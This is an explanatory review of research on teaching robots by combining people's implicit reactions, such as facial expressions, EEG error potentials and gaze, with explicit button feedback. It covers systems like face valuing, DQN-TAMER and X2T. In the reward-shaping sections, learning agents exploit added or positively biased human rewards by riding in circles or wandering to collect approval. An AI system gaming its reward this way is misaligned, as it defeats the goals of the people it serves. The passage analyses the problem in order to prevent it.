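# Combining people's implicit reactions with explicit feedback when teaching robots

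## Implicit cues, explicit feedback and the ways to combine them

Robots that adapt to people mostly learn from signals people send on purpose. Someone presses a button marked "good" or "bad", picks the better of two motions, demonstrates a task, or moves the robot's arm by hand. People also react to robots without meaning to teach them anything. They frown, hesitate, or do part of the job themselves, and their brains produce responses that scalp electrodes can measure. A small body of research in human-robot interaction, machine learning and brain-machine interfaces tries to use both kinds of signal at once.

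In *Towards Better Robot Learners*, the Yale roboticist Kate Candon (2025) gives the example of a person and a robot making a pepperoni pizza. The robot has the general recipe but doesn't know that this person puts the pepperoni on before the cheese. When it passes the tomato sauce, the person presses the "good job" button. It then hands over the cheese too early. The mistake is too small for the person to bother pressing "bad job", so they roll their eyes and set the cheese aside. A robot that learns only from the buttons receives one positive press and misses the evidence of a mistake in the eye roll and the unused cheese.

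### Where intent draws the line

Explicit feedback is a signal that a person gives on purpose to teach the robot, such as a button press, a stated choice, a demonstration or a correction. Evaluative feedback is the least informative kind because it indicates only whether the robot's behaviour was good or bad. A correction provides more information because it changes what the robot is doing or shows what it should have done. An implicit cue is a reaction or behaviour that the person did not mean as teaching but that carries information about what they want. It can be an eye roll, a facial expression, a brain response, the time someone takes to answer, or the person's next action in the task.

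Implicit and explicit feedback differ in intent. Candon (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback*, describes implicit signals as ones that people convey inadvertently, or "leak". But a camera can't record intent, and the same movement can be implicit or explicit. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, point out that several earlier experiments asked participants to teach with their faces. A smile under those instructions is closer to explicit feedback. They also warn that people who learn that a robot adapts to their face may start making expressions on purpose. The difference also affects detection, because spontaneous expressions can involve tiny muscle movements that last less than half a second, and vision systems trained on acted, exaggerated faces can miss them.

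Speech can also be hard to classify as implicit or explicit. "Good job" is explicit feedback, but a sarcastic tone can contradict the words. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon says she is unsure which category language belongs in. Moving the cheese is ambiguous too, since the person may have set it aside because it was in the way or pushed it aside pointedly as a signal to the robot.

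### Reward, policy, value

Most of the systems that combine the two kinds of signal rest on reinforcement learning, which Akalin and Loutfi (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, describe as learning by trial and error from a reward or penalty. At each step the robot observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule by which it chooses its action in each situation. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

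return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.73 to the return. The value of a situation is the return the robot can expect from there onwards, so a move that looks harmless now can still lead to a low-value situation.

Some reward comes from the task itself, such as a point for reaching the goal or a penalty for hitting an obstacle. This task reward is often sparse, and a robot may explore for hours before it happens to reach the goal. Human feedback can fill the gaps between these rewards. Akalin and Loutfi distinguish feedback that judges an action the robot has already taken from feedback that steers what it does next. Systems usually treat the press of a "good job" button as a judgement and a correction as steering.

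Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would make it sensible. If a person reaches for the pepperoni when the cheese is just as close, a reward function that ranks pepperoni above cheese explains the reach better than one that does the reverse. But people make mistakes, and sometimes they grab whatever is nearest, so the calculation includes a rationality coefficient, β, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow their preferences. A common version makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(β × reward). If the rewards of two options differ by 1, the model predicts that the person will pick the better one 52% of the time when β is 0.1, 73% when β is 1, and nearly 100% when β is 10. The same reach for the pepperoni can therefore be weak or nearly conclusive evidence, depending on β, which somebody has to choose or estimate.

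### From a brain response to a probability

The most heavily studied cue in this literature is the error-related potential (ErrP), a brain response that follows when a person sees or makes an error. Researchers measure it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews the first decade of attempts to use it in machines. When people press the wrong key in a fast choice task, a negative deflection appears over the front and centre of the scalp about 50 to 100 milliseconds later, and a positive one follows further back. A similar pattern appears when people watch another person or a device make the mistake, which makes the signal interesting for robotics. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* describes these observation errors as by far the most explored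 type in systems that record from outside the skull.

When a machine carries out the wrong command, the typical waveform (the average after errors minus the average after correct actions) has a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one at about 250 and a larger positive one at about 320. The timing varies between tasks; *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* reports main peaks at around 300 and 500 milliseconds.

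Exactly what the error-related potential (ErrP) marks is less settled than its name suggests. Chavarriaga and colleagues favour the view that it arises when an outcome differs from what the person expected. The rarity of errors also matters somewhat, since the response was smaller, though still present, in experiments where the device erred on 40 or 50% of trials. It also shrinks when people only monitor a device instead of controlling it, so a bored observer is a poor source of ErrPs.

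Averages over many trials look clean, but a robot has to use single trials. It therefore needs a decoder, a model that turns a raw reaction, such as a camera image or a brain recording, into an estimate such as "the person saw an error". In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used existing brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot violate their expectations. They filtered the signal to keep frequencies between 1 and 20 hertz and cut out a two-second window for each event. With 32 electrodes and 256 readings a second, each window is a grid of 32 by 512 numbers. EEGNet, a small neural network trained on windows labelled "error" or "no error", uses this grid to calculate p, the estimated probability that the window contains an error-related potential (ErrP). The robot's reward is 1 − p, so a window with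 p = 0.9 gives a reward of 0.1, and one with p = 0.2 gives 0.8.

Accuracy is only moderate. Kim and colleagues report mostly 70 to 90%, with some people barely above chance. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite about 80% for an early cursor experiment, and the three experiments in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* averaged between 72.5 and 74.3% during live use.

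These figures make the decoder look better than it is when errors are rare. Suppose it is right four times out of five, on errors and correct actions alike, and the robot errs once in ten actions. Over 100 actions, it flags 8 of the 10 errors but also 18 of the 90 correct actions, so fewer than a third of its alarms are for real errors. A robot that stopped at every alarm would be maddening to work with. A learning algorithm that averages the same output over thousands of steps can tolerate far more noise, so the accuracy a decoder needs depends on how its output is used. Even a perfect decoder would only match a press of the "bad job" button, because an ErrP doesn't indicate what the robot should have done instead.

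### Why presses run short

Implicit reactions are noisy signals, and they are appealing mainly because people don't press feedback buttons reliably. Akalin and Loutfi note that teachers give less feedback as training goes on, out of boredom or fatigue, and that they give more reward than punishment. Both habits get worse when the teacher also has their own work to do.

Candon, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Verbally Soliciting Human Feedback in Continuous Human-Robot Collaboration*, measured how often people gave a robot explicit feedback during a game. Seventy-one people played six rounds of Space Invaders, each about a minute and a half long, with a small humanoid Nao robot that sat on the table beside them and controlled a second spaceship. The experimenter asked them beforehand to help train the robot to be a good teammate. They could press the up arrow to tell it "good job" and the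 down arrow to tell it "bad job". The median rate was about four presses a minute, or roughly six in a game. Rates ranged from 0 to 160 a minute, and 83.5% of all presses were positive. Candon attributed the low numbers to people being busy playing, AIhub reports. The instructions may also have contributed, since participants were told that the robot would not change its behaviour during the session.

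The experiment was designed to test whether the robot could fix the shortage of feedback by asking for more. In the third and fourth games, the robot's spaceship began crossing over to help on the player's side of the screen, and the robot reminded the player once per game to give feedback. Half the participants heard the reminder before the new behaviour and half after it. The wording also varied, between "so I am a better player" and "so we are a better team". In the ten seconds after the reminder, people who heard it before the behaviour gave feedback at a rate of 22.0 presses a minute, compared with 12.0 for those who heard it afterwards. They also responded sooner, after 3.2 seconds instead of 6.4. The "we" wording had no effect on the number of presses, but it made people feel that their feedback was more helpful and the robot less annoying.

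The gain is small in absolute terms, since 22 presses a minute comes to fewer than four presses over ten seconds, compared with two. The reminder made no detectable difference across whole games, and its effect had already weakened by the second time people heard it. The two timing groups had also pressed at different rates in the first two games, before any reminder. Candon and colleagues adjusted for this with four measures, including how much each person had pressed in the tutorial. The effect seems real, but a robot can't rely on reminders for a steady supply of feedback.

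More prompting can also lower the quality of feedback. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had 48 people sort crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot carried the crates back and forth. The participants also rated, thumbs up or thumbs down, whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The analysis excluded four people who never gave a rating. Among the rest, those who rated whenever they liked did so 5.2 times on average, and those prompted after every third crate did so 9.2 times. The extra ratings did not measurably increase workload. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, against 78% of the unprompted ones, and the unprompted ratings were a much better guide to how safe people later said they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues concede that their design may have skewed the prompted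 ratings, because the prompt arrived just as the robot finished a delivery and an automatic safety stop meant that the distance was always technically sufficient. Still, people who give feedback unasked usually have a reason, and scheduled prompts add ratings that people give only because they were asked.

### From reactions alone to both together

If people won't press feedback buttons, a robot could try to learn from their reactions alone. EMPATHIC, the 2020 system from Cui and colleagues, is the clearest attempt to do this. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that gained 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on its score, so they had reason to care, and the researchers told them only that the study was recording their reactions. A neural network then learned to predict the taxi's reward from a short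 window of facial movements and head motion, without any information about what the taxi was doing. When the taxi learned live from the faces of ten new people, it beat a random policy with nine of them, and with seven it ended up favouring a reward ranking that leads to the best behaviour. The same network, adapted to videos of a robot sorting cans, ranked eight robot motions in an order that correlated at 0.70 with the true one (on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). These are good results for faces alone, but the conditions were easy, since the viewers only had to watch and the taxi had just three kinds of event to tell apart. Even so, when six of the researchers tried to infer the rewards from the recorded faces themselves, only one did significantly better than chance.

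According to AIhub, Candon also planned at first to spend the doctorate learning from implicit signals only, and in an early online study, people's faces predicted fairly well which behaviour they preferred in a game partner. But some of the largest reactions had nothing to do with the partner, and Candon came to think that cues were too hard to interpret on their own. The argument for combining cues with explicit feedback is that each covers a weakness of the other. Button presses are scarce, but their meaning is fairly clear, so they can help interpret facial reactions. Cues are harder to interpret, but they arrive all the time and take no extra effort from the person. The aim, as Candon (2026) states it in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, is to get more feedback out of a collaboration without adding to the burden of teaching.

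### What a cue can do in the system

Fusion means using implicit cues and explicit signals together in one learning or control system, and the cue can take on quite different jobs within it:

- As extra reward, the decoded cue becomes a number that the system adds to the task reward, as Kim and colleagues do with 1 − p.
- As a signal whose meaning the system learns from presses, the cue starts out uninterpreted, and the person's own button presses establish what that person's face means, which is the idea behind a 2016 method called face valuing.
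- As a trigger for a correction, a decoded error makes the machine stop, undo its last step or ask for help, much as the cursor in one experiment that Chavarriaga and colleagues describe jumped back to its previous position.
- As a weight on a demonstration or choice, the cue changes how much the explicit signal counts, so that, in an example from Candon, a "bad job" press with an eye roll counts for more than one that follows a hesitation.
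- As separate evidence in a joint estimate, the cue and the press each have their own probability model and the system searches for the preferences that best explain both, the approach that Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, took with real pizza-making.

The extra-reward design fits the idea of fusion a little loosely, because the other signal is often the task's own score rather than deliberate human teaching.

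Whether any of these is worth building depends on how much teaching effort it saves and how much bias it adds. Teaching effort is the work teaching requires of the person, measured in presses, corrections, time or reported workload. A cue saves effort if the robot gets equally good with less of it than explicit feedback alone would have required. The total should include the effort of using the cue itself, such as fitting an electrode cap or sitting through a calibration session. A faster learning curve is encouraging, but it measures the robot's practice time and, on its own, is weak evidence that the person spent less time teaching.

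Bias in a decoder is harder to spot than random error. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, because good actions still receive higher rewards than bad ones on average. But if a decoder consistently mistakes surprise for disapproval, and the robot's fast movements startle people, the robot will learn to be slow whether or not anyone wanted that, and more data will only reinforce the habit. The best places to look for this bias are moments when the implicit cue and the explicit feedback give opposite judgements of the same behaviour. If a person scowls while pressing "good job", for example, the system has to choose one signal or discount both.

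## Learning what a face means from button presses

EMPATHIC could learn what faces meant because the taxi's score provided the correct answers during training. A robot in someone's kitchen has no such score, but it may get a few button presses. Face valuing, an early system from the University of Alberta, used such presses to learn what one person's expressions meant. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) tested it on a simulated task inspired by prosthetic arms. These arms need a suitable grip for each object, and their wearers may find explicit feedback especially demanding.

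On the screen, a coloured box stands for the object and a blue outline for the grip. The grip fits if the outline is as wide as the box. The agent (the program in charge of the hand) starts at a "grip-changing station", picks a grip and moves ten steps to the object, so a perfect episode takes 11 steps, at ten steps a second. The user has one button, which they press to object. A press gives the agent a reward of −5 and forces it back to the station, the only place where it can change its grip. Every other step, including a successful grasp, gives a reward of 0.

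The agent's only input is a webcam image of the user's face, so it can't see the object or its own grip. Software finds 68 landmarks in each image, and the system keeps the 23 that mark the eyebrows and mouth. It then lays four overlapping grids of 10 by 10 cells over the possible positions of each point. That makes 23 × 4 × 100 = 9,200 features, of which 92 are on at any moment, one in each grid for each point. When an eyebrow moves slightly, some of its cells stay on, so what the agent learns about one frown carries over to similar frowns.

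### How a frown gets its value

The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), estimates the return for each action the agent could take, given the features that are on. Since presses are the only source of reward here, the estimate is a forecast of presses. Zero means that the agent expects none, and a negative number means that some are probably coming. After each step the algorithm computes an error:

error = reward + estimate for the next action − estimate for the action just taken

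It then adds a small fraction of that error to the old estimate. Suppose the fraction is 0.1 and all estimates start at 0. The agent picks a grip that is too narrow, and the user frowns. The agent moves forward anyway, and the user presses the button. The error is −5, so the estimate for moving forward when the agent sees that frown drops to −0.5.

The λ in the algorithm's name sets how much of the correction goes to earlier steps. If λ is 0.9, the step before the press gets 90% of the correction and the one before that gets 81%. A face often changes before the hand reaches the button, so correcting earlier steps can teach the agent to treat that change as a warning.

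The next time the frown appears, the agent estimates the value of moving forward at −0.5 and of changing the grip at still about 0, so it changes the grip. When the user smiles, moving forward brings no press, and its estimated value stays near 0. Swapping a good grip for another would bring back the frown and the risk of more presses. Over time the agent learned to keep switching grips at the station and to move forward only when it saw what Veeriah and colleagues call a "go ahead" expression.

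The button presses labeled the user's expressions, so nobody had to label them by hand. The agent can apply what it learns to any object, because this user frowns at a bad grip in much the same way whatever the box looks like. It uses the expression to predict later reward, whereas *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the expression as an immediate reward.

### Fewer presses than what?

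Both experiments compared the face-valuing agent with one that used the same algorithm and button but had no camera. This second agent's inputs were labels for the current object and grip. One user trained both agents without knowing which was running, in sessions of 15 episodes that the researchers repeated five times.

The first experiment varied the number of objects and grips. *Beyond Clever Hans* (Veeraiah, 2017), the first author's master's thesis (under a different spelling of the name), lists nine combinations of two, four or eight objects with two, four or eight grips. The face-valuing agent needed fewer presses when there were many combinations to learn. With only two grips, the agent without the face did better. That makes sense because if one of two grips is wrong, the other must be right, so one press is enough to identify the right grip. The face-valuing agent first has to use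 presses to learn what the face means.

In the second experiment, each episode used a new object, and the agent had five grips to choose from. Over 15 episodes, the face-valuing agent needed an average of 137.4 button presses, compared with 623.6 for the agent that didn't use the face. That is about 9 presses per object instead of 42, a 78% reduction.

The comparison agent had little chance of doing well in this experiment because it knew objects only by their labels, and a new label gave it no information about the right grip. Veeraiah acknowledges that it could not reuse what it had learned. An agent that could see the width of the box might have managed without the face, since width determines whether a grip fits. Even an agent that saw nothing could have done well by ruling out each grip that led to a button press. With five grips, one of them right, and one press per wrong attempt, it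 would have needed at most four presses per object, or 60 over the whole session, which is less than half the number the face-valuing agent used.

Smiles also gave the agent that saw the face positive feedback, which the other agent lacked because the button could only mean "no". A second button for "go ahead" might have closed part of the gap, but no experiment included one. No agent received both the face and the labels, so the results don't show how much a face adds for a robot that already recognises the object.

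The only user was a well-trained person whom the researchers asked to be as expressive as possible and to choose simple, repeatable expressions. The thesis takes its title from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioners relax when its hoof reached the right number of taps. Those questioners didn't know they were giving the answer away, whereas the Alberta user made expressions deliberately for the camera.

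Veeraiah later tested a version with five people who had never used the system. One part of the learner predicted reward from the face and the other used that prediction to choose actions, so the prediction could in principle be reused on another task. The novices finished the 15 episodes faster with face valuing (p = 0.02). This is evidence that the method can work for more than one person, but the result is about time rather than button presses, and Veeraiah acknowledges that the experiments assumed users would produce expressions.

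### From the hand to the face

The drop from 624 presses to 137 probably saved some teaching effort, but less than the size of the drop suggests. The second experiment also took fewer time steps with the face, which shortened the session for the user. But Veeriah and colleagues did not count expressions or measure workload. The agent read the face ten times a second, so the user had to keep watching and making expressions that the camera could tell apart. Smiles and frowns must have replaced some of the missing presses.

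The reward design also favors waiting. The agent receives no penalty for a step at the station, and without a discount factor a late grasp earns as much reward as an early one. The agent therefore has no reason to risk a guess when it can wait for the user to approve, and the delay inconveniences only the user.

*Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) discusses this burden more openly. It describes the signals that a person and a machine come to share as a form of capital, which takes effort to establish and maintain. For someone with a prosthetic arm, moving that effort from the hand to the face may be worthwhile even if the total stays the same.

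Veeriah and colleagues present the face as a way of judging the agent's behaviour, in contrast to systems that use it as a control channel, such as wheelchairs that turn when the driver makes a preset expression. Their agent does differ from these systems, because it learned what expressions mean from its user. But when the agent waits for a smile before moving, the smile works like a start button. Once the user notices this and smiles to make the hand move, the smile has become a command. It is also weaker evidence of what the user likes, because someone may smile just to get the episode over with.

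### When the smile fades

Button presses become rare as the agent improves, and from then on the agent relies on the user's face alone. Veeraiah assumes that the user's body language keeps the same meaning, but sessions of 15 episodes are too short to test this.

If a user gets used to the system and stops smiling at good grips, the agent may misread the neutral face as disapproval, because during training this user looked neutral or sad when the grip was wrong. If so, the agent would go past the right grip and keep switching. The user couldn't fix this with the button, which can only be used to punish. Even if the agent happened to step forward, it would learn little from the lack of a press, because the algorithm compares that step with the next one, which has the same neutral face and the same low estimate. The estimate would start to recover only when the agent completed a grasp.

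The reverse change is easier to correct. If the user starts to smile in amusement at the agent's blunders, the agent takes the smile as approval and continues with a bad grip. The user then presses the button, and the agent learns that the smile no longer signals approval. Presses can therefore correct mistaken readings of approval, but mistaken readings of disapproval may last a long time.

Expressions do seem to fade somewhat in practice. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) found less facial movement in the Space Invaders study when the robot crossed the screen for the last time in the fourth game than when it first did so in the third. In a second set of recordings, 40 people became slightly less expressive towards a robot photographer over 24 of its actions, but the trend was weak, and people became more expressive during the short run-up to each photo. *Human strategies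 for correcting `human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025) describes similar habituation, with participants usually reacting more strongly to the robot's first error than to its last.

Reactions to repeated errors sometimes grow rather than fade, so designers can't simply raise a decoder's sensitivity over time. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) describes people who were confused when a robot first failed in conversation and became visibly frustrated as it kept failing. Past errors can also change how people react to correct actions. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of a coffee-making robot, 43% of repeat users walked away, looked at their phones or otherwise disengaged. The same share reacted when an earlier error did not happen again, in one case with a smile and a thumbs up. A detector that looks only for unusual facial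 movement can mistake such relief for alarm. All the false alarms in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) came from reactions to other robot actions, including correct ones.

### Calibrating for one person

The 2022 error-detection study also found that no two participants reacted alike, even to the same error, which is a good reason to fit a decoder to each person. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, measured how much this could help. Twenty-five people wore a neck-mounted camera while they watched videos, some of which showed people or robots making mistakes. A decoder trained on other people recognised reactions to mistakes with 65.8% accuracy, while one trained on 5% of the same person's data reached 84.7%. The second figure is probably too high, because the 5% was sampled at random, so many test moments came from the same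 reactions as the training moments. The labels also came from the type of video, and a robot at work would not have such labels.

X2T, a typing interface for people who can't use a keyboard, gets its labels from the backspace key. Gao, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *X2T*, had 12 people select words by looking at them, while a webcam and a default gaze tracker estimated which of eight words they meant. If the user deleted a word, the system recorded a reward of 0 for that combination of eye image and word, and otherwise it recorded 1. It then chose words with a probability proportional to

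default tracker's probability × predicted chance of no backspace

Suppose the tracker gives one word 0.5 and another 0.3, but the user has usually deleted the first word after similar eye images. The predicted chance of no backspace is therefore 0.2 for the first word and 0.9 for the second. Multiplying each word's two numbers gives 0.10 and 0.27, so the second word is now nearly three times as likely as the first.

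Accuracy improved for 10 of the 12 users. The default tracker, calibrated once at the start, got worse during the session, possibly because heads moved and the light changed, while X2T stayed as accurate as it was at the start. People delete wrong words anyway, so calibrating X2T takes them almost no extra effort, and it continues for as long as they type. What the model learns is also highly specific to each person. In a separate test on handwriting, a model trained on one person's letters was right only a few per cent of the time on someone else's.

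*ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to a simulated robot arm, which 12 people steered with their eyes to flip switches and reach for bottles. After each attempt, the user pressed a button to mark success or failure. It is hard to tell from a failure alone what the user wanted, so the system assumed that the user would keep trying the same task. When an attempt succeeded, the system used the result to reinterpret the user's gaze during the failed attempts. In tests with simulated users, this raised success on the switch task from 54% to 83%.

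With real users, ASHA at first performed about as well as an interface calibrated once, then overtook it after about 20 attempts. The fixed interface was trained on people's gaze while they watched videos of the robot, and Chen and colleagues suspect that people look at things differently when they are in control. If so, calibrating a decoder while people only watch may train it on the wrong behaviour. Changes in lighting or head position could also explain the gap.

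Gaze is a deliberate input in both systems, so they are good evidence that presses can calibrate a noisy signal but weaker evidence about spontaneous reactions. People also adapted readily to the decoder. Some ASHA users exaggerated their gaze to correct the robot. Gao and colleagues replayed eye images that people had produced for the default tracker, and X2T did worse on them than on images people had produced for X2T. This mutual adjustment helps a control interface, but it is a problem for a robot meant to read spontaneous reactions, because people may start using those reactions as commands. Face valuing carries the same risk.

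*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) describes a more recent system that uses reactions people didn't mean as input. A robot arm watches people's faces and listens for remarks while it helps them with assembly and packing. When more than half of a four-second window of facial movement looks like a response to an error, the arm pauses and asks something like "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person says that all is well, the system temporarily raises its threshold for facial reactions. In a study with 28 participants, half of whom used a robot that relied on spoken reports alone, the new system detected errors faster. The study did not test the threshold adjustment separately. A confirmed error leaves the threshold unchanged, so someone with a very still face never gets a more sensitive detector.

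The explicit signal may not be needed at all. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) proves that an agent can work out what feedback means without knowing the reward if three assumptions hold. The feedback must carry information about the hidden reward, it must not depend on the action or situation once the reward is given, and random actions must usually turn out badly. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to recommender systems, where the same click can mean satisfaction from one user and dislike from another. Faces fit the second assumption poorly, since a fast movement can startle people whether or not they wanted it.

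## Adding decoded reactions to the task's own reward

The face-valuing agent had only a button to learn from. Many robots also get a task reward. Adding a person's decoded reactions to that reward is the obvious way to use them, but it makes the decoder's mistakes and the person's habits part of the robot's goal, because the robot then tries to maximize the sum. DQN-TAMER, a method from the University of Tokyo and the company Preferred Networks, keeps the two signals separate until the agent chooses an action.

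### Two predictions, one choice

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined two existing algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network, Q, that estimates the return of each available action from the task rewards. Deep TAMER trains another network, H, to predict how a person would judge each action, with +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. H predicts only the immediate judgement and doesn't add up future ones. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

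α_q × Q + α_h × H

Both weights start at 1. The human weight, α_h, is then multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The person's feedback guides the agent's early exploration, and the task reward gradually takes over.

Suppose Q is 0.2 higher for turning left than for turning right, while H is 1.0 higher for turning right. At first the agent turns right, because 1.0 outweighs 0.2. If the estimates stay the same, it switches to turning left once α_h drops below 0.2, after about 16,100 steps.

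How long the person's influence lasts also depends on the size of the task's rewards. In the maze that Arakawa and colleagues used, each step has a reward of −0.01. Moving away from the goal instead of towards it adds two steps, which lowers the total task reward by 0.02, whereas the gap between approval and disapproval is 2. Ignoring discounting, H would outweigh the task's reward for about 46,000 steps. In their taxi game each step has a reward of −1, so the same mistake lowers the total by 2 and, with the same weights, the two terms are about equal from the start.

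People also react late, so a signal may refer to any of several recent actions. DQN-TAMER treats the last three as equally likely targets and moves H's prediction for each of them towards the signal. This credits some actions for reactions they didn't cause, but over many signals, H's predictions should end up higher for the actions the person approves of than for the others.

### Simulated teachers, then a real face

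In the main experiments, Arakawa and colleagues used programs instead of people to give feedback, so they could average 30 runs per setting and change one property of the teacher at a time. In the 8-by-8 maze, the agent started five squares from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. The simulated teacher gave +1 when a move reduced the distance to the goal, measured as if there were no walls, and −1 otherwise. In the taxi game, the agent had to fetch a passenger and then drive to a destination, so the teacher judged moves by the distance to the passenger before the pickup and by the distance to the destination afterwards.

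When feedback arrived immediately, simply adding it to the maze reward beat a DQN that used the maze reward alone. The gain disappeared when 60% of the signals arrived one step late and 10% arrived two steps late. DQN-TAMER coped better with these delays, even though it assumed the wrong distribution for them. However, Poole and Lee (2021) report in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that Deep TAMER did well with one assumed distribution of delays and far worse with another.

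All the methods learned more slowly when feedback was rarer, and Deep TAMER was affected most. In a further test, the teacher left after 30 episodes. Deep TAMER then stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task reward and outperformed the other methods in both games. A person could therefore reduce their teaching effort by helping only at the start. But these teachers never got bored, and they disapproved as readily as they approved, unlike the Space Invaders players, who mostly pressed "good job".

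Only the final demonstration, with a small robot car in a physical maze, used facial expressions. A camera captured the person's expressions, and a neural network sorted them into eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The classifier flipped about 15% of the signals. Arakawa and colleagues write that the car still learned well, but the evidence is thin. They don't report the number of participants, a success rate or a comparison with a car that learned without facial feedback, and they refer readers to a video for the learning process. The car might have eventually learned the maze from the task reward alone, so we can't tell how much the facial feedback contributed.

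The method can plausibly tolerate random flips at this rate. If 85% of the signals for a good action are +1 and 15% are −1, they average +0.7. The signals for a bad action average −0.7, so H still ranks the two correctly. Flips that cluster in particular situations are more dangerous. If the classifier mistakes a squint of concentration at every junction for anger, H will steer the car away from junctions.

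### How an added reward moves the goal

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) illustrate its risk with an agent that learns to ride a bicycle to a distant goal. Extra rewards for balancing, meant to help it learn, can add up to more than the reward for arriving. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the best policy may be to ride in circles.

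Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. The designer gives every situation s a number, its potential Φ(s), and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves to a new situation s′:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting (γ = 1), a step from five squares away to four adds +1 to the reward, and the step back adds −1. The added rewards around any loop sum to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. With discounting, the intermediate potentials still cancel, so the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. The policy that was best for the original task therefore stays best, however poorly the designer chose the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form, apart from one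 that rescales the original reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks.

Human reactions rarely fit the formula, because someone who smiles at a move won't necessarily frown when the robot undoes it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and a cheerful observer smiles at three moves out of four and frowns at the fourth. If a smile counts as +1 and a frown as −1, wandering adds 2 to the reward every four steps. Without discounting, 20 steps of wandering give as much reward as reaching the goal, and the agent can keep wandering to collect more. Poole and Lee describe this problem in earlier experiments that used human feedback as the reward. People's feedback tended to be positive, and agents exploited it by behaving in ways their teachers hadn't intended.

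The simulated maze teacher was almost free of this bias. It gave +1 for a step closer and −1 for a step away, which is nearly the reward that a potential equal to minus the distance would give. The maze results are therefore a poor guide to how much bias real reactions would add.

DQN-TAMER's safeguards come from older work with button feedback. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, trained models of people's feedback in advance and combined them with the task reward in four ways. They tested these on two standard problems, driving a weak car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. Two methods that affect only the choice of action worked best on both. One adds the weighted human prediction to Q when the agent chooses, as DQN-TAMER does, and the other sometimes selects the action using the human model alone. Adding the prediction to the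 reward improved performance on the car task but made no significant difference on the pole task, even at the best weight they tried. They used only two trainers' models for the car and one for the pole, and the pole trainer was one of the researchers.

Steering the agent's choice of actions also lets Q keep learning from task rewards alone, so its values stay accurate for the task while the person influences what the agent does. If the human weight later fades to zero, the agent can act on those values straight away. An agent that has added reactions to its reward must unlearn their effect on its value estimates. Under either design, a biased H can misdirect the agent while the human weight is high.

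### Brain responses in three simple games

Error-related potentials (ErrPs) avoid part of the delay problem because they follow an error at a fairly predictable interval. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) recorded five people watching an agent play three simple grid games at one move every 1.5 seconds. In the most direct version, a decoder checked the person's response to every move, and the system reduced the game reward when the decoder detected an ErrP. The agent learned faster with each person's signals than without them.

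This version needed an average of about 2,070 decoded responses per person in the maze game. At 1.5 seconds a move, a person would have to watch for about 52 minutes to provide enough responses for one training run. The recording sessions lasted less than 15 minutes per game, and the learning curves are averages of ten runs, so these agents must have learned from reused recordings.

Xu and colleagues then reduced the watching time by collecting the brain responses before training. Each person watched 10 or 20 complete games, and the decoder labelled every move as an error or not. From these labels the system inferred a value, Q_h, for each move, using the same kind of exponential choice model as in inverse reinforcement learning. It looked for values that would make the person likely to choose the moves without an ErrP and unlikely to choose those with one. Because the model treats choices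 as a matter of probability, a few wrong labels don't overturn the rest. The system then calculated an added reward for each move:

added reward = Q_h(s, a) + t(s) − γ × max [Q_h(s′, a′) + t(s′)]

Here a is the move, s′ is the situation it leads to, and the maximum is over the next moves a′. The term t(s) smooths the values where labels are scarce. The formula combines a potential-based reward, which can't change the best policy, with a penalty for any move the model ranks below the person's favourite. That penalty can change the best policy if the model is wrong about the favourite.

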